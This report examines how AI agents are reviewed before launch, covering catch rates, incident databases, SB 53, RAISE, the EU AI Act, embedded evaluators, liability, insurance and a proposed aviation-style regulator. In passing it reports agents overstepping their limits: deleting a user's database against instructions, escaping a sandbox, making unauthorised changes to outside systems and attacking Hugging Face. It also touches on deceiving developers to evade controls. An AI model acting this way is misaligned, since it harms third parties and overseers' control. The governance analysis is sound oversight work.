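Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. The agent had the access that the product normally gave it, so the fault lay in what Replit had approved. It isn't publicly known whether Replit never tested for such a deletion or considered the risk and accepted it.

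A court or tribunal case can sometimes reveal more. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal disagreed in February 2024 and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The system was a chatbot, not an agent, but the refund agent could make the same mistake. A test that compared the chatbot's answers with the published policy would probably have caught the error. The ruling does not show whether Air Canada reviewed the chatbot without running such a test or did not review it at all.

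### The catch rate

The obvious way to judge a review process is to ask what share of the failures it stops. This is its catch rate:

catch rate = failures caught ÷ (failures caught + failures escaped).

If the retailer's reviewers find 12 faults in the refund agent before launch and three more appear in use, the catch rate appears to be 80%. If there are another nine that nobody has noticed, the true rate is 50%. The retailer would need to decide in advance what counts as a fault, because catching a hundred spelling mistakes before launch could otherwise produce a high catch rate even if reviewers missed a theft.

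Nobody can calculate this rate for AI agents from public data, because developers and deployers seldom publish the failures they catch. When they do, it is usually because they have to explain a decision. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, it disclosed that an early version had escaped a sandbox at a researcher's request and then gone further than the researcher had asked, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper had the story.

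Failures that escape review can also go unrecorded. Some remain unnoticed, as Anthropic's did for months. Companies know about others but don't treat them as incidents. In June a wiki moderator was deleting unwanted edits by OpenAI's agents, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had classified the behaviour as a research matter, not a security one. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in documents such as system cards. It now keeps a public record of harm to outsiders, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, in which it ranks the July attack as the most severe so far.

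METR wants developers to log such events systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. It had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Legal duties to report serious incidents may also improve the count of failures that reviewers missed, but they won't show how many reviewers caught.

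Publicly known failures come disproportionately from large or well-known companies. In VentureBeat's June survey alone, nearly 80 organisations reported failing a customer after tests had found no problems, far more than the number of deployers whose failures have made the news. The Amazon outage became public because four people spoke to the Financial Times, and Lemkin already had an audience when he described his lost database. A small firm whose agent sends a few hundred wrong invoices is unlikely to get press coverage.

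Incident databases that rely on news reports have these gaps too, and the incidents in them are hard to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that has at least two entries for the Meta incident, both with summaries written by AI. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the other company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. An analyst counting entries would count this incident twice. Counting by cause might merge it with the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, since all three arose in Irregular's tests. The analyst would also need the review's records to sort entries by what the review had done, and news stories seldom contain them.

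An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate better with its own data. It can plant known faults in a copy of the agent and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 16 out of 20, their catch rate for faults of that kind is about 80%. It can also have two reviewers work separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first finds ten faults and the second finds nine, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's ten, or 60%. If the second reviewer's nine faults are also 60% of the total, there are about 15 faults. Together the reviewers found 13, so about two remain and their combined catch rate is roughly 87%.

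Both methods make the review look more thorough than it was if some faults are much harder to find than others. People plant only the faults they can imagine, and two reviewers with similar training will overlook similar things, so their lists agree too closely. Neither method would have revealed that Anthropic lacked a test with no permitted solution. To find faults of that sort, the retailer has to trace each serious error found in its checks of live decisions back to what the four department heads knew when they approved the launch.

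## Laws, outside assessors and insurers

The organisations whose reviews missed these failures were mostly checking their own work. An outside reviewer could correct for this, but only if it acts before launch, sees the relevant evidence and can stop the launch. In the United States, no outsider meets all three conditions for a frontier model.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates how AI developers decide whether to deploy a model but leaves the decision to them. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must explain how the company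 reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

The law therefore requires a kind of gate, but lets each developer decide how strict to make it. Developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks, which gives OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* some legal force. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

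New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed the ban.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | No |
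| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | They can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's review of its agents' records costs $1 million every two days.

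Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could see more than the public can learn from a published framework. But OpenAI released two versions of Astra within three months in 2026, so an annual audit would often examine a launch decision long after the launch.

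Incident reports also arrive too late to affect the launch, though they could inform the next one. Their value depends on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether SB 53 required a report.

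### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before release. Developers that sign the Act's code of practice also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally before it goes on the market. The Commission can request documents, test the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing it.

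For deployers, the more important rules concern "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or deciding claims for public benefits. Before selling a system for such a use, the supplier must show that the system meets requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of these uses, the supplier may do this assessment itself. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before first using the system. These rules would probably cover a benefits office's agent but not the retailer's refund agent.

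These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses like those above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). An employer can therefore launch a résumé-screening agent today without the checks that the Act will require, although discrimination and privacy law already apply.

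### Federal testing in the United States

No federal law requires developers to have a frontier model tested before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as a call for government to work "collaboratively with the private sector". The testing framework that followed is voluntary and lets companies submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

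In September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

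The federal government has set a firmer rule for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, and gave them a year to bring existing systems into line or stop using them. The rule can block an agency from using a system, but the agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver, so the organisation that wants the system also decides whether it must comply.

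State AI laws may not last in their present form, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override them. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the framework as not yet enacted.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside testers work inside their companies, where they can examine training, monitoring and internal use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

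OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their access is narrower.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
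| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitors is planned | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

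Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. Under the rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo must either get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information or establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

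Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access the company refused. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages could have been useful in June, when on-call staff decided a test could continue despite an alarm. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

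### How far assessors can influence a launch

None of these assessors can veto a release. They can embarrass a company by publishing their findings, but perhaps only after the launch. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could exploit, but it also means customers may start using a model before they learn what the assessors found.

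Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and argued that there was very little risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release, which is evidence that reviewers could not have used before the launch.

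Giving an assessor closer access does not necessarily let the public check its findings. METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions about risk. A committee of the British parliament asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

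Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its work still has value, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disclosed how much the company removed.

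At OpenAI, an outside assessor's findings can at least reach people who can stop a launch. Transluce will send its unredacted report to the board's Safety and Security Committee, though it cannot make the committee act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, explains that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety decisions. Delaware's statement also confirmed that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

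### Liability for what an agent says and does

Deployers also face pressure from courts, which can make them pay for an agent's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the bereavement discount, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but if the retailer's refund agent promises a refund that the policy forbids, the retailer will still struggle to blame the agent.

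Courts have also held companies to what their software did. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court found that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules better than an agent whose choices its programmers cannot predict.

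In a later American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the software supplier Workday, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over seek to join. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, suppliers will have a stronger reason to test how customers use their products.

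The EU is also extending liability for defective products to software. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, people can claim for injury, damage to property or the destruction of personal data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer if an agent wrongly refused them a refund.

### Insurance and contracts

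An insurer has a financial reason to examine an agent before launch, but many insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A retailer that assumes its existing policy covers its refund agent may discover an exclusion only when it makes a claim.

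Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began assessing AI systems and offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for some losses when a system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links cover to an audit against its own standard for agents. These insurers assess systems before launch and may see test results that customers never do. They can refuse cover, but a refusal stops a launch only if the deployer, its bank or its customers insist on insurance.

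Contracts determine who bears the losses that insurance doesn't cover. Suppliers often limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for its model and a leak of addresses costs it $2 million, such a limit would let it recover at most 3% of the loss from the supplier. A careful buyer asks for a higher limit for data breaches, prompt notice of incidents, warning before the model changes and the right to see test results.

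Large buyers can get stricter terms from AI suppliers. In 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent, and to require notice before suppliers add new AI features. Agencies can refuse to buy from a company that won't agree, but this only blocks the product for that customer.

### Launches that outsiders did change

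There is no publicly known case in which SB 53, the EU AI Act, an embedded assessor or an insurer stopped or delayed an agent's launch. Some of these checks are only weeks old, and companies may have dropped plans they expected a regulator or insurer to reject.

Privacy regulators have interrupted and delayed the release of chatbots. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it added privacy information and controls. That June, Google postponed the European launch of Bard after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched it there a month later, with changes. These regulators had a broad law and the power to halt the use of data, and they did not need to measure how dangerous a model was.

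### Amodei's proposal for aviation-style rules

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a regulator that can stop a launch. It describes SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported, as transparency laws suited to a time when the risks were less clear. Amodei now wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aircraft makers need FAA certification for a new design before selling it, and the agency can ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months.

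Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test the most capable models for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that accelerates the other three

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds fines that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026).

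In November Amodei proposed that legislation also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Congress has passed no such law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Critics doubt that a regulator would know enough to use such a power well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a competing plan from OpenAI, argues that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, self-improvement or even dangerous ability in biology and cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal body would develop the measures later with the companies it evaluates. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, so a bad measure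 would do less damage than under Anthropic's plan. The Boeing 737 MAX is also a warning. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before it was grounded. Private testers could supply expertise that the government lacks, but METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that even experts with good access can find the evidence ambiguous.

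Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for aircraft. The FAA takes roughly five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, whereas OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within seven weeks. A three-month review could end after the developer had moved on to another model, and it would also delay versions that fixed a known fault. Officials would have reason to be slow, because they would be blamed less for holding back a safe model than for passing a dangerous one. Amodei warns of this danger in medicine, where he says slow approvals could "jam or overload" the system as AI produces more drugs. Assessors who followed a model through training could shorten the final review, which is a practical reason to combine embedded assessment with a power to block launches.

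The rules could also favour large companies. If testing cost $10 million per model, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on each release, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Large developers would also have more staff to help write the standards. Anthropic, which proposed the rules, is itself a large developer. The proposal's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but also a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.
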